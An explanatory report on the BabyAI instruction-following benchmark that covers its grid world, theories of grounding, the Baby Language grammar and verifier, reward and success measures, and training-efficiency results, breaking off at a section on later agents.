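# Instruction following in grid worlds: what BabyAI and similar benchmarks test and what they leave out

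## The grid world, the agent and what grounding means

BabyAI is a benchmark for artificial agents that follow written instructions. It consists of a small simulated world containing coloured objects, a set of English commands such as "put the red ball next to the green box", and a program that checks whether the agent has carried them out. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) presented it in *BabyAI* as a step towards people teaching machines language directly. A person would give an instruction, watch the agent try, and advise it on how to continue. This takes a lot of human time, so they first wanted to measure how much teaching an agent needs, using a world that required little enough computation to run many times.

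Researchers commonly say that agents trained in grid worlds learn "grounded" language, meaning that the agent's words have some connection to things. How strong this claim is depends on what the world contains, what form the agent observes it in, and which of several meanings of "grounded" is used.

### The world and the agent's view of it

A grid world is a simulated world divided into square cells, in which an agent moves one cell at a time. BabyAI runs on MiniGrid, grid-world software that the BabyAI team wrote after finding existing platforms inadequate for their purpose. The Farama Foundation, which looks after open-source software for this kind of research, now maintains MiniGrid and the BabyAI levels together.

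Each cell holds at most one object. BabyAI's objects are walls, doors, keys, balls and boxes. Walls are always grey, and the other objects can be red, green, blue, purple, yellow or grey. BabyAI has 19 levels, each a family of similar tasks. The easier levels take place in one room of six by six cells. Most of the harder ones use nine such rooms, arranged three by three, with randomly placed doors between them. A door is open, closed or locked, and a locked door opens only with a key of the same colour. The agent can carry keys, balls and boxes, and sometimes has to move one because it blocks the way.

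The agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle and done. Toggling opens a door directly in front of the agent. The agent can move forward only if the next cell is empty or contains an open door.

At every step the agent receives the command as a string of text and a view of the seven-by-seven square of cells ahead of it. The agent's own cell is in the middle of the nearest row, so the view reaches six cells forward and three to either side. Walls and closed doors block the view. MiniGrid supplies three whole numbers for each cell, 147 in all. They encode the type of object, its colour, and whether a door is open, closed or locked. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants* gives the codes. A ball is 6 and red is 0, so a red ball is (6, 0, 0), and a locked blue door is (4, 2, 2). In the standard set-up, the agent never receives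 the coloured pictures of the grid that illustrate papers on BabyAI.

### "Go to the red ball", step by step

A mission is an instruction paired with the starting state of the world in which the agent must carry it out. In the GoToRedBall level, the instruction is always "go to the red ball", and the single room also contains other objects as distractors.

Number the columns 1 to 6 from west to east and the rows 1 to 6 from north to south. Suppose that the agent starts in the north-west corner facing east, and that the red ball lies at column 5, row 5. There is also a red box at column 6, row 1, a green ball at column 3, row 4, and a grey key at column 2, row 5. One successful run goes like this:

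| Action | Agent's place and heading afterwards | Objects in view |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | column 1, row 1, east | red box, green ball |
| turn right | column 1, row 1, south | green ball, grey key |
| forward | column 1, row 2, south | green ball, grey key |
| turn left | column 1, row 2, east | red box, green ball, grey key, red ball |
| forward, four times | column 5, row 2, east | red box, red ball |
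| turn right | column 5, row 2, south | green ball, grey key, red ball |
| forward, twice | column 5, row 4, south | green ball, grey key, red ball directly ahead |

The episode ends after ten actions. Eight would have been enough if the agent had known the ball's position from the start; it used the other two to search. The run was fairly long for this level, where the platform's demonstrations average a little over five actions.

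From its starting corner, the agent cannot see four cells in the opposite corner whichever way it turns, and the ball is in one of them. An agent with the rule "turn until a red ball appears" would keep turning until its time ran out. It does better if it keeps some record of having already looked, which requires an internal memory because its view shows only what is in front of it at that moment. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues built such a memory into their own agent. With nine rooms there is far more to keep track of, and a demonstration of the corresponding "go to" level takes about 57 actions on average.

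The agent does not have to recognise that it has completed this BabyAI mission. According to the Farama Foundation's *Go To Red Ball*, the episode ends when the agent reaches the ball or runs out of steps, and the "done" action is unused, so an agent that reaches the ball by accident still succeeds. In another MiniGrid task, described in the Farama Foundation's *Go To Object*, the agent must perform "done" next to the right object to earn its reward.

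The level also doesn't require reading. Its command never changes, so an agent could ignore the text and get a perfect score by always approaching red balls. The Farama Foundation itself says the level "doesn't make use of language". Varying the command is not enough to change this. The Farama Foundation's *Go To Red Blue Ball* describes a level where the command sometimes names a red ball and sometimes a blue one, but none of the distractors is a ball of either colour, so an agent can succeed by approaching whichever red or blue ball it finds. In GoToLocal, the agent does need the text. The Farama Foundation's *Go To Local* lists commands that combine any of six colours with "ball", "box" or "key", which gives eighteen commands, and with several objects in the room the agent has to use the text to pick the right one.

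### Two ways of training an agent

In imitation learning the agent copies recorded demonstrations. In BabyAI these come from a hand-written program, the bot, which stands in for a human teacher. At each step of a demonstration, the training procedure adjusts the agent's neural network to make the bot's action more likely. Reinforcement learning uses no demonstrations. The agent acts, at first more or less at random, and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward, which in BabyAI comes only on completing the whole mission. A demonstration of the run above therefore supplies ten corrections, one per action, while a practice run of the same length supplies a single number at the end, which is zero if the agent missed the ball. This is a large part of the reason to expect trial and error to need more runs than copying. Reinforcement learning needs no teacher here, but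 only because a program gives the rewards. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues point out that rewards would also take a lot of human effort if a person had to judge every attempt.

### What grounding means

At the start of training, the word "ball" and the number 6, which represents a ball in the agent's observations, are both arbitrary tokens to the network. By the end of training on a level like GoToLocal, the agent responds to the word "ball" by moving towards cells containing a 6. Grounding, in the broad sense, is this connection between words and the objects, properties and actions they stand for.

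In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad gives the classic statement of why the connection is a problem. He asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to further entries. Somebody who already speaks another language might just manage it, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and their experience of the world. Somebody with no first language could not, because each meaningless string would lead only to more meaningless strings. Harnad argues that a program that manipulates symbols purely by their shape is in the second position. We can interpret its output, but the meaning is then in our heads and not in the program.

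Harnad also sketched a solution that starts from the senses. A system first needs internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors, which let it tell one horse from another. It then needs to filter these down to the features that horses share and that mules and donkeys lack, and a neural network could learn that filter from examples. The name "horse" attaches to the filtered features. Once "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded this way, "zebra" can get its meaning from the description "a horse with stripes", and a person who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from that alone.

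Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that tying words to sensory representations only connects one thing inside the system to another, and leaves open how either is connected to the world. They argue that some language models can have the right relation to the world even if their training data is only text, particularly after further training on human judgements of their answers. By contrast, *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) keeps Harnad's demand as a condition on general intelligence, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) treats text by itself as ungrounded.

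A BabyAI score cannot settle this dispute, because it measures what an agent does, and the dispute is about whether the agent's internal states have intrinsic meaning. Harnad limits the problem to models of the mind in a footnote. If symbols alone gave engineers all the performance they wanted, there would be no reason to insist that the symbols have intrinsic meaning.

For reading benchmark results a more practical division is available. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, who converted BabyAI's world into text for use with language models, distinguish three things that researchers have meant by the word:

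- *Direct grounding* ties elementary words, such as the names of objects, to stable patterns in perception. Harnad's "horse" is an example.
- *Grounding transfer* ties abstract or higher-order words to simpler ones that already have a footing, as with "zebra".
- *Functional grounding* is being able to use words to predict and control what happens in a particular environment.

The command "open the blue door" shows what functional grounding adds. To follow it reliably, an agent needs more than a link between "blue door" and a pair of numbers. Its behaviour must also reflect facts that aren't in the command: toggling works only from directly in front of the door, a locked blue door needs a blue key, and the key may be in another room behind a ball or box that blocks the way. The definition also ties grounding to a "particular environment". An agent that learns that a key fits every door of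 its colour has learned a rule of MiniGrid that doesn't hold in most buildings.

### How little the agent has to perceive

Of the three senses, BabyAI mostly tests the functional one. It requires little grounding transfer, because its vocabulary consists almost entirely of concrete words for colours, objects, positions and simple actions. It also requires little direct grounding, because the input format already identifies each object's type and colour and encodes them separately. Harnad's difficulty was that horses differ in appearance, and each looks different from different angles, so a system must discover for itself what they have in common. In MiniGrid, every red ball is (6, 0, 0), at any distance and from any side. The agent still has to learn that "ball" goes with 6 and "red" with 0, but this is closer to learning a short code table than to learning to recognise objects by sight.

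The platform's developers were aware of this and tried an alternative in *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020), replacing the three integers with an eight-by-eight-pixel colour image of each cell. They trained agents by reinforcement learning on six of the easier levels. At the usual training settings, the agents failed to learn the two hardest of the six from pixels. With a lower learning rate they learned all six, and on GoToRedBall they needed about 155,000 practice episodes from pixels, compared with 263,000 from the original integers. These results are better evidence that the pictures were easy than that perception was never much of an obstacle, since MiniGrid draws the same ball in the same way every time. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that even the pixel version leaves out lighting, changes of viewpoint and objects that partly hide one another. Training on images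 also ran more slowly, so they kept a symbolic input.

Linguists also use "grounding" for the way two people in conversation make sure they have understood each other, by asking, rephrasing and keeping track of what the other is trying to convey. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this communicative grounding, and Carta and colleagues' division does not cover it. The standard BabyAI agent has no chance to do this, because its command arrives as text without a speaker and none of its seven actions lets it ask a question.

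### Where BabyAI came from

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, took typed English commands such as "Pick up a big red block" and moved objects in a simulated "blocks world". As Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it, the meanings were all in the code. Winograd wrote rules for analysing sentences, for inferring where a block was after a move and for changing the scene, as well as axioms, for example that no two blocks can occupy the same place. BabyAI also has hand-written meanings, but they are in the teacher, a bot that receives each instruction as a ready-made tree of parts instead of an English sentence and breaks it down into sub-goals. The learning agent receives the sentence and has to learn what it means from demonstrations or rewards.

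By 2018, agents were learning to follow instructions in many other worlds. Some researchers collected directions that people had written in ordinary English. Others, including Hermann and colleagues (2017) and Chaplot and colleagues (2018), generated artificial commands in 3D simulations. These looked far better than a grid, but the agent could only walk around, not move objects. An earlier grid world by Bahdanau and colleagues showed the agent the entire grid at once. BabyAI's designers gave up realism for speed. A 3D world takes much more computation, while MiniGrid runs at over 3,000 frames per second on a laptop. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) reports that reinforcement learning researchers have widely adopted MiniGrid.

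BabyAI was new in combining objects that the agent can move, a partial view of the world, and the bot, a simulated teacher that can produce a new demonstration for any mission. It also replaced the usual sentence templates, in which a program fills the blanks in a fixed phrase, with Baby Language, a small subset of English. Its grammar generates every command, and its definitions specify what each command requires.

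## What the instructions and the success check require

A Baby Language command tells the agent to go to something, pick something up, open a door, or put one thing next to another. Each object description starts with "a" or "the", may include one of six colours, names a door, ball, box or key, and may end with "on your left", "on your right", "in front of you" or "behind you". "And" can join two clauses into a pair. "Then" or "after you" can be used once per command, with a single clause or a pair on each side. The longest commands therefore have four clauses, as in "pick up a key and open the red door, then go to the ball behind you and put a box next to the key".

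Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues give the number of possible instructions as 2.48 × 10¹⁹. It follows from the grammar by multiplication:

| Unit | Choices | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Description of one type of object | 2 articles × 7 colour options (six, or none) × 5 location options (four, or none) | 70 |
| "Go to" clause | any of the four types | 280 |
| "Pick up" clause | ball, box or key | 210 |
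| "Open" clause | door | 70 |
| "Put ... next to" clause | ball, box or key, next to any of the four types | 210 × 280 = 58,800 |
| All clauses | sum of the four rows above | 59,360 |
| Part | one clause, or two joined by "and" | 59,360 + 59,360² ≈ 3.52 × 10⁹ |
| Instruction | one part, or two joined by "then" or "after you" | 3.52 × 10⁹ + 2 × (3.52 × 10⁹)² ≈ 2.48 × 10¹⁹ |

Most of the possible instructions come from "put", the only command that takes two descriptions. About 96% of them consist of four "put" clauses. Without "put", there would be 560 clauses and about 2 × 10¹¹ instructions, roughly a hundred-millionth of the total.

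Many of the instructions are also equivalent. "Open the door, then go to the key" and "go to the key after you open the door" require the same actions in the same order, and swapping two clauses joined by "and" doesn't change the task. The choice between "a" and "the" also makes no practical difference, as explained below. Counting equivalent instructions once leaves about 1.3 × 10¹⁶, roughly 1/2,000 of the original number.

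That is still far too many for an agent to memorise one by one, so the language is reasonable for studying how agents combine words. Its range of meaning is too narrow for studying breadth, though, because the whole grammar uses 31 different words, including "of" and "to", and has one fixed phrase for each kind of action. An early copy of BabyAI in Facebook's *modeling long term future*, the code for a study of a different question, is a little more varied. It has nine ways of saying "pick up", among them "grasp", "get" and "go fetch", while the published grammar has only "pick up".

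### How the verifier decides

The verifier is the program that checks whether the agent's actions have fulfilled the instruction. In the early code, it runs after every action and applies a test to each kind of clause. For "go to", the cell directly in front of the agent must contain an object that fits the description. For "pick up", the agent must be holding such an object and must have been holding nothing one step earlier. For "open", the agent must be facing an open door that fits the description, no matter who opened it or when. The early code has no "put" command or unordered "and", so for those this report relies on Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues' description of the finished language.

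The instruction "go to a red door" allows the agent to choose any red door, while "the red door" suggests that there is only one. When only one door is red, both phrases pick out the same door, so an agent can ignore the article and still succeed. If there are several red doors, an English speaker told to go to "the red door" would probably ask which one, but the early verifier accepts any of them.

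"And" requires the agent to complete both clauses in either order, while "then" and "after" fix the order. "After" is harder to interpret than "then" because the clause that comes second in the sentence must be carried out first. An agent that always carried out clauses in the order they appear would follow "then" correctly but fail every instruction that uses "after".

However, an agent that follows the clauses in the wrong order can still succeed, though it takes some extra steps. Suppose the command is "open the red door, then open the blue door", and the agent opens the blue door first. The early verifier checks one clause at a time, so at this point it checks only whether the red door is open, and opening the blue door has no effect. The agent can then open the red door and return to the blue one, which is still open. The episode counts as a success as soon as the agent faces it.

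Location phrases have a looser meaning than they would in conversation. For a one-clause command, the early verifier interprets them relative to the agent's starting cell and direction. Anything further forward than that cell is "in front of you", however far to the side it is. In the GoToRedBall mission from the previous section, the agent started in the north-west corner facing east. The red ball was four columns ahead and four rows to the right, so it was both "in front of you" and "on your right". The red box, straight ahead along the north wall, was only "in front of you". These labels don't change when the agent turns or walks, so the agent has to keep track of its starting cell and direction to use them.

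The location phrases in Baby Language are at least a partial exception to Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues' description of the language as unambiguous to human readers. The early level FourObjsS5 puts four identical objects in the four rooms around the agent and uses a location phrase to say which to pick up. The level's description refers to "the correct one", but often two or three objects fit the phrase. If the phrase is "on your left", the object in the left-hand room always fits, and the objects in the rooms ahead and behind each have about a one in three chance of also lying to the left of the agent's starting position. An agent that chose one of the four at random would therefore satisfy the verifier about 42% of the time, rather than the 25% that the level's description implies.

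### Thirteen competencies and nineteen levels

The designers built the levels from a list of thirteen informally defined competencies. Seven concern the world: moving around a room, ignoring grey boxes, ignoring distractors of any kind, finding a way through nine connected rooms, moving objects that block the way, unlocking a door when the instruction asks for it, and unlocking one when the instruction doesn't mention it. The other six concern language: the four kinds of command, location phrases, and sequences.

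An identical command can demand very different things on different levels:

| Level | World | Example command | Competencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToObj | one room containing one object | "go to the blue key" | moving around a room |
| GoToLocal | one room containing several objects | "go to the blue key" | moving around a room, ignoring distractors, "go to" |
| GoToImpUnlock | nine rooms, with a locked door | "go to the blue key" | those of GoToLocal, finding a way through the rooms, unlocking without being told to |
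| BossLevel | nine rooms | any sentence of the grammar | all thirteen |

In GoToObj the agent can ignore the command, because the only object in the room is always the right one. BossLevel includes everything in the other eighteen levels, according to the Farama Foundation's *BabyAI Environments*. A "BabyAI score" therefore means little without the name of the level, especially now that there are many variants. MiniGrid 3.0.0 has 96 registered BabyAI environments, according to EnvPool, a library for running many simulated environments in parallel.

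The designers wrote each level's generator so that an agent with the competencies listed for that level can solve every mission. They did not make sure that an agent lacking one of them would fail, so a successful agent has not necessarily learned everything on the list. For example, GoToLocal lists understanding "go to" as a competency, but whether an agent needs to understand the command to score well depends on what happens when it goes to the wrong object.

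### What the commands leave out

Baby Language commands describe results and leave out most of the steps. In GoToImpUnlock, the command "go to the blue key" doesn't mention a lock, but the agent may have to discover that the blue key isn't in any room it can reach, find the locked door, notice its colour, search the other rooms for a key of that colour, carry it back and unlock the door.

Having to work out the missing steps makes BabyAI more than a test of matching words to pictures, but the demand is narrow. The steps always follow from the rules for doors, keys and obstacles, which are the same in every mission. An agent can learn them as habits, such as fetching the key of the same colour when it meets a locked door. It never has to work out anything about the person giving the command, such as what they want the key for.

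The check also doesn't cover side effects. An agent that opens every door and leaves boxes all over the floor on its way to the blue key counts as having fulfilled the command just as fully as one that walks straight there. Most people who asked someone to fetch a key from their house would not consider the two equally good.

### The reward formula

An agent that completes its mission at step n receives a reward of

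1 − 0.9 × n / n_max,

where n_max is the number of steps allowed. An agent that runs out of steps gets 0. If a mission allowed 64 steps and the agent finished in 20, it would earn 1 − 0.9 × 20/64, or about 0.72. Finishing on the very last step would earn 0.1. The limit varies between missions, so 64 is only an example. Carta and colleagues multiplied every reward by 20 when training on their text version of BabyAI, which leaves the order of better and worse runs unchanged.

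The success rate, by contrast, is the share of missions completed within the step limit, so a success in 20 steps counts the same as one in 64. This difference matters when judging whether an agent reads the instruction. An agent that goes to four wrong objects before the right one has the same success rate as an agent that goes straight there, but a lower reward. Still, average reward is hard to interpret on its own. An average of 0.5 could come from an agent that always succeeds a little over halfway through the step limit, or from one that succeeds almost at once in half its missions and fails in the rest.

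### What an agent could score without reading

In the ordinary levels of the early code, the agent can go to or pick up a wrong object, or open a wrong door, without being penalized or ending the episode. The verifier has no outcome for failure and returns only whether the mission is complete yet. The rules in the current documentation have the same structure. According to the Farama Foundation, a GoToLocal episode ends when the agent reaches the object or runs out of steps, and Farama Foundation's *Boss Level* gives the corresponding two conditions for the hardest level.

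An agent could therefore do well by trying every object. For example, the early version of a level called PickupDist puts five different objects in one room and asks for one of them by type, by colour or by both. The room measures seven by seven cells including its walls, and the agent has 196 steps. An agent that cannot read the command, but can see the objects and remember which ones it has tried, could pick up each object in turn and put it down if nothing happens. If it takes five steps to reach each object and two more to pick it up and drop it, the agent gets through all five in about 35 steps.

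An agent that ignored the command and tried each object in turn would have a success rate close to 100%. Its reward would also be only slightly lower than that of an agent that followed the command. Even when the right object came last, it would earn about 0.84, compared with about 0.97 for an agent that read the command and went straight to the right object in six steps.

The same strategy works for "go to" commands. Carta and colleagues used a room with nine objects, eight of them distractors. At five steps per object, a full tour takes 45 steps, which would fit within a limit of 64. A sequence such as "go to the ball, then go to the box" needs at most two tours, since the agent will reach the ball during the first and the box by the end of the second.

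This approach works much less well on "put" commands. With nine objects, there are 72 ways to choose one to move and another to put it next to, and each attempt involves a walk, a pick-up, another walk and a drop. Some attempts would cover several pairs at once, because an object can end up beside two others, but a systematic search would still take hundreds of steps. A high success rate on "put" missions under a tight step limit is therefore better evidence that an agent reads the instructions than the same rate on "go to" missions.

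These are calculations from the rules, and they limit what a score can prove even if no one builds such an agent. Carta and colleagues also measured a baseline with an agent that chose its actions at random. It succeeded in 0.30 of "go to" missions, with a margin of error of 0.05, but in only 0.05 of missions that required picking up two objects in a given order. Both tasks took place in a single room, and the gap between them shows how much the success rate of random actions depends on the command.

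The random agent's success rate of 0.30 is sometimes the only baseline available, and it is too low for judging how well a trained agent understands commands. A random agent ignores its surroundings as well as the command, so it bumps into walls, turns in circles and wastes steps on useless actions. Training can remove these faults without teaching the agent a single word. If a trained agent succeeds in 0.8 of "go to" missions, some of its advantage over 0.30 may come from understanding the command and some from learning to move efficiently between objects, and the success rate doesn't separate the two.

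### Telling reading from searching

The most direct remedy is to make the agent's first choice final. BabyAI's early code already contains levels that do this, which the developers labelled "Debug". In PickupDistDebug the episode ends as soon as the agent picks up anything, right or wrong, so trying every object no longer works. An agent that picked up one of the five objects without reading the command would be right 20% of the time when the command gave both colour and type, about 29% when it gave only the colour, and about 44% when it gave only the type, because other objects in the room may fit a vaguer description. The three kinds of command are equally common, so the average is about 31%. This one rule change would lower the success rate of an agent that ignores the command from nearly 100% to about 31%, while an agent that reads it would lose almost nothing. Farama Foundation's *Pickup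 Dist* still includes a level of this name among its registered variants.

OpenTwoDoorsDebug is a similar early level for word order, where the episode ends if the agent opens the second door before the first. The "done" action in MiniGrid's Go To Object task makes the agent declare its choice, but this helps only if wrong declarations are penalized. Otherwise, the agent could search by saying "done" beside each object in turn until it found the right one.

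Experimenters can also keep the rules the same and change the command. They could train a second copy of the agent with the text blanked out, which would show how well that network can do within that step limit by movement and search alone. Or they could give a trained agent the command from a different mission and still check its actions against the original one. An agent that ignores words would do as well as before, while one that uses them would head towards the wrong object. It might still come across the right one later, so the object it goes to first is more informative than whether it eventually succeeds.

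The cleanest way to test the smaller words is to compare two missions that start in the same state and whose commands differ in one place, such as "go to the ball on your left" and "go to the ball on your right" in a room with a red ball on each side. An agent that understands the location phrase should go to a different ball each time. Tests of "and" and "then" have to check the order in which the agent completes the clauses. If the command uses "then", the agent should always complete the first clause first, but if it uses "and", the agent should be free to start with whichever object is nearer.

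## Experiments on how much training instruction following takes

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues wanted people to be able to teach agents because they expected users to want to adapt even advanced assistants to their own needs. In 2018, neural networks needed hundreds of thousands of demonstrations or millions of rewards to learn simple instructions, far more than a human teacher could supply. The first BabyAI experiments measured how many demonstrations or practice episodes an ordinary network needed to follow instructions almost without error.

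### The network

The baseline agent consists of standard parts. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) encodes the instruction. It processes one word at a time, updating a list of numbers after each, and the final list serves as a summary of the instruction. The network starts with no knowledge of English.

A convolutional network processes the agent's view of the grid by applying the same small filters at every position. It outputs a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers. Each map records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position.

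The words then alter the feature maps through two FiLM layers. FiLM stands for feature-wise linear modulation. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, developed it for answering questions about pictures, where it roughly halved the error rate of comparable earlier methods. From the summary of the command, the network computes two numbers for each feature map c, a scale γ_c and a shift β_c. It then replaces every value F_c in that map with

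γ_c × F_c + β_c.

Suppose one map contains a 1 wherever there is a red object and a 0 elsewhere, and another map does the same for balls. The command "go to the red ball" could set the scale to 1 for these two maps and shut off the maps for other colours and types by setting their scale to 0. A later filter that adds up the maps would give 2 at the red ball, 1 at a red box or a green ball, and 0 elsewhere. If the next FiLM layer subtracts 1 and the network replaces negative numbers with 0, only the red ball remains. "Go to the green key" would pick out a different object with the same filters. A trained network's features are rarely this tidy, but Perez and colleagues list scaling, shutting off and thresholding among the operations a FiLM layer can perform.

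The scale and shift are the same at every position, so the command can change which features the network responds to but can't directly select positions in the image. Perez and colleagues found that their network still relied mainly on the parts of the picture the question was about, because the relevant features were active only there.

The last part is the memory, a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. At each step it combines the output of the FiLM layers with what it has stored, and the agent uses the result to choose one of its seven actions. The smaller version has 128 memory units and the larger has 2,048. During training, error signals pass back through at most 20 steps in the small version and 80 in the large one, so an error at the hundredth action can't directly change what the network stored at the tenth. On five of the 19 levels, including BossLevel, the average demonstration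 is longer than 80 actions.

### The bot

The bot that supplies the demonstrations keeps a stack of subgoals and always works on the top one. The six kinds of subgoal are open, close, pick up, drop, go next to something, and explore. Suppose the command is "go to the blue key" and the key is behind a locked red door. The bot starts with the subgoal "go next to the blue key". It hasn't seen the key yet, so it puts "explore" on top of the stack. Exploring brings it to the locked door, so it has to find a red key, which may require more exploring or moving a ball out of the way. When the bot completes a subgoal, it removes that subgoal from the stack and returns to the one underneath.

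The bot also tracks which cells it has seen and plans its route using only those, so it never walks straight to an object it couldn't know about. This makes it a fair model for the learner to imitate. However, the learner receives only the bot's observations and actions, not its stack. When the bot turns aside to fetch a red key, the demonstration shows only turns and steps under the command "go to the blue key", with no explanation for the detour. The learner has to work out the connection between red doors and red keys from many such detours.

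### Measuring sample efficiency

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues count a level as solved when an agent succeeds in at least 99% of missions. Sample efficiency is the number of demonstrations or reinforcement learning episodes an agent needs to reach that rate. For reinforcement learning, they trained ten agents per level and noted when each agent's smoothed success rate passed 99%.

Measuring how many demonstrations imitation learning needs takes more work, because each candidate number requires its own training run. The team first trained three agents on a million demonstrations to find out how long training on a level normally takes. They then trained more agents on a series of datasets, each about 15% larger than the one before, and recorded the best success rate each agent reached within twice the normal time. They fitted a curve to the results above 95% and calculated a range for the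 number of demonstrations at which it crosses 99%.

The number of demonstrations an agent needs depends heavily on the success rate required. When Hui and colleagues retrained the 2018 agent on GoToLocal, it succeeded in 72.5% of missions after 5,000 demonstrations, 95.3% after 50,000 and 97.8% after 100,000. By the original estimate, it needs at least 148,000 to reach 99%, about three times as many as it needs to reach 95%.

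### Results from 2018

The estimates cover six of the easier levels:

| Level | Demonstrations needed | Reinforcement learning episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBallGrey | 8,400–12,400 | 15,900–17,400 |
| GoToRedBall | 50,000–62,000 | 261,000–334,000 |
| GoToLocal | 148,000–193,000 | 903,000–1,114,000 |
| PickupLoc | 204,000–241,000 | 1,447,000–1,643,000 |
| PutNextLocal | 245,000–323,000 | 2,186,000–2,727,000 |
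| GoTo | 341,000–409,000 | 816,000–1,964,000 |

The first three rows give a rough idea of why some levels take more demonstrations than others. The agent can ignore the command in both GoToRedBallGrey and GoToRedBall. The distractors are grey boxes in GoToRedBallGrey and objects of any type and colour in GoToRedBall, and this change alone makes the agent need about five times as many demonstrations. GoToLocal introduces eighteen different commands, and the number of demonstrations roughly triples again. The agent must learn both to understand these commands and to recognise eighteen kinds of object as possible goals, so language accounts for only part of the increase.

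In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) repeated three of the imitation measurements with the same network. They needed 125,000 demonstrations for GoToLocal, 250,000 for PutNextLocal and 354,000 for PickupLoc. They describe these numbers as very close to the originals, but the PickupLoc figure is almost 50% above the top of the 2018 range, so the estimates are best read as orders of magnitude.

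A human teacher could not realistically give this many demonstrations. If a person could demonstrate a GoToLocal mission in ten seconds, 148,000 demonstrations would take about 410 hours. GoTo has nine rooms and much longer missions, so if each took a minute, 341,000 demonstrations would take nearly three years of full-time work. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that sample efficiency would have to improve by at least a factor of a thousand before teaching by real people became realistic. On the same assumptions, a thousandfold improvement would reduce the teaching time to about half an hour for GoToLocal and a working day for GoTo. No people taught agents in these experiments, so the factor is a judgement about how much teaching people would tolerate.

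The team also trained the larger network on a million demonstrations of each of the 19 levels. It reached 99% on eleven of them. The weakest results were 87.7% on SynthSeq, 87.2% on GoToImpUnlock and 77% on BossLevel.

### Teaching more efficiently

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues tried several ways to make each demonstration more useful. In interactive teaching, they trained an agent on 1,024 demonstrations and looked for missions it failed. The bot then demonstrated those missions, which increased the dataset by about 19%, and they trained a new agent from scratch on the larger dataset. In a separate experiment, they replaced the bot with an agent that had already learned the level by reinforcement learning.

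| Level | Bot, random missions | Bot, missions the agent failed | Trained agent as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBallGrey | 8,400–12,400 | 1,700–1,900 | 1,500–2,100 |
| GoToRedBall | 50,000–62,000 | 32,000–36,000 | 37,000–45,000 |
| GoToLocal | 148,000–193,000 | 93,000–107,000 | 74,000–82,000 |

Interactive teaching reduced the number of demonstrations needed most on the easiest level, and by less than half on the other two. That number doesn't include the work of checking the agent's attempts to find the failures. Once an agent succeeds in 98% of missions, a teacher would have to watch about fifty attempts to find one that needed a demonstration.

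On all three levels, the learner needed fewer demonstrations from the trained agent than from the bot. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues attribute this to the agent and the learner having the same type of network. A person's habits might be harder for a network to copy than the bot's, in which case the figures for the bot would underestimate how many demonstrations a human teacher would have to give.

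They also tested curricula, in which the agent learns an easier level before a harder one. After training on GoToLocal, agents needed 183,000–216,000 demonstrations to learn GoTo instead of 341,000–409,000, and 71,000–89,000 to learn PickupLoc instead of 204,000–241,000. The reduction for PutNextLocal was smaller. Training first on GoToObjMaze, where the agent searches nine rooms for the only object, raised the number for GoTo to 444,000–602,000. Practice at searching a maze apparently didn't help once the agent also had to read the command.

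These numbers exclude the demonstrations of the easier level. Adding the 148,000–193,000 that GoToLocal requires brings the total for GoTo to 331,000–409,000, which is not meaningfully fewer than without the curriculum. PutNextLocal would need more demonstrations than without it. Such a curriculum reduces the total number of demonstrations only if several later levels can share the same early training.

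### BabyAI 1.1

In 2020, Hui and colleagues made three changes to the agent. They removed an early pooling step, which had merged neighbouring positions in the view and lost some detail about where things were. They introduced residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that information can reach later layers unaltered. They also changed how the network processes the three whole numbers that describe each cell. The 2018 network treated these codes as quantities, as if a ball (6) were one and a half times a door (4). The new network uses each code to look up a list of 128 learned numbers and averages the three lists, an approach known as "bag of words".

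Removing the pooling reduced the number of episodes that reinforcement learning needed for GoToLocal from about 1.3 million to 381,000. Adding the residual connections halved the number needed for PutNextLocal but raised the number for GoTo from 454,000 to 813,000. In imitation learning, the new cell encoding often mattered most. With 10,000 demonstrations of GoTo, the 2018 agent succeeded in 70.4% of missions, an agent with the first two changes in 76.3%, and an agent with all three in 96.1%. But with 10,000 demonstrations of PutNextLocal, the agent with all three succeeded in 24.9% of missions and the 2018 agent in 39.1%. The newer agent did better only with more data.

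None of the three changes involves how the agent processes the command. To a good extent, the 2018 experiments therefore measured how hard it was for one particular network to use its input codes and its view of the room, rather than how hard it is to learn language.

With a million demonstrations per level, the new agent reached 99% on fifteen levels instead of eleven. Its score rose from 77% to 90.4% on BossLevel but fell from 87.2% to 84.0% on GoToImpUnlock. Each score comes from 512 test missions, so the 3.2-point fall could easily be due to the choice of missions, but the gain on BossLevel is too large to explain that way.

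A larger uncertainty is that Hui and colleagues trained only one agent per level for this comparison, so each result depends on a single random seed, the number that determines chance events in training such as the network's initial values. Scores on BossLevel can vary a great deal between seeds. In *Think Before You Act*, Mezghani, Bojanowski and colleagues (2023) trained a different network three times on a million demonstrations of that level. It averaged 73.6% with a standard error of 8 points, which implies that runs differed by well over ten points. A second run of the BabyAI 1.1 agent might have scored noticeably higher or lower than 90.4%.

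*LLM-BabyBench* (2025) excludes the levels GoToImpUnlock, Unlock and PutNext because their generators can produce missions that no agent can solve. In one example, the agent must open a green door, but the only green key is locked behind it. Such missions were probably rare in the version that Hui and colleagues used, since their agent succeeded in every test mission on Unlock. Still, a perfect score on GoToImpUnlock may not be possible.

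### Later agents

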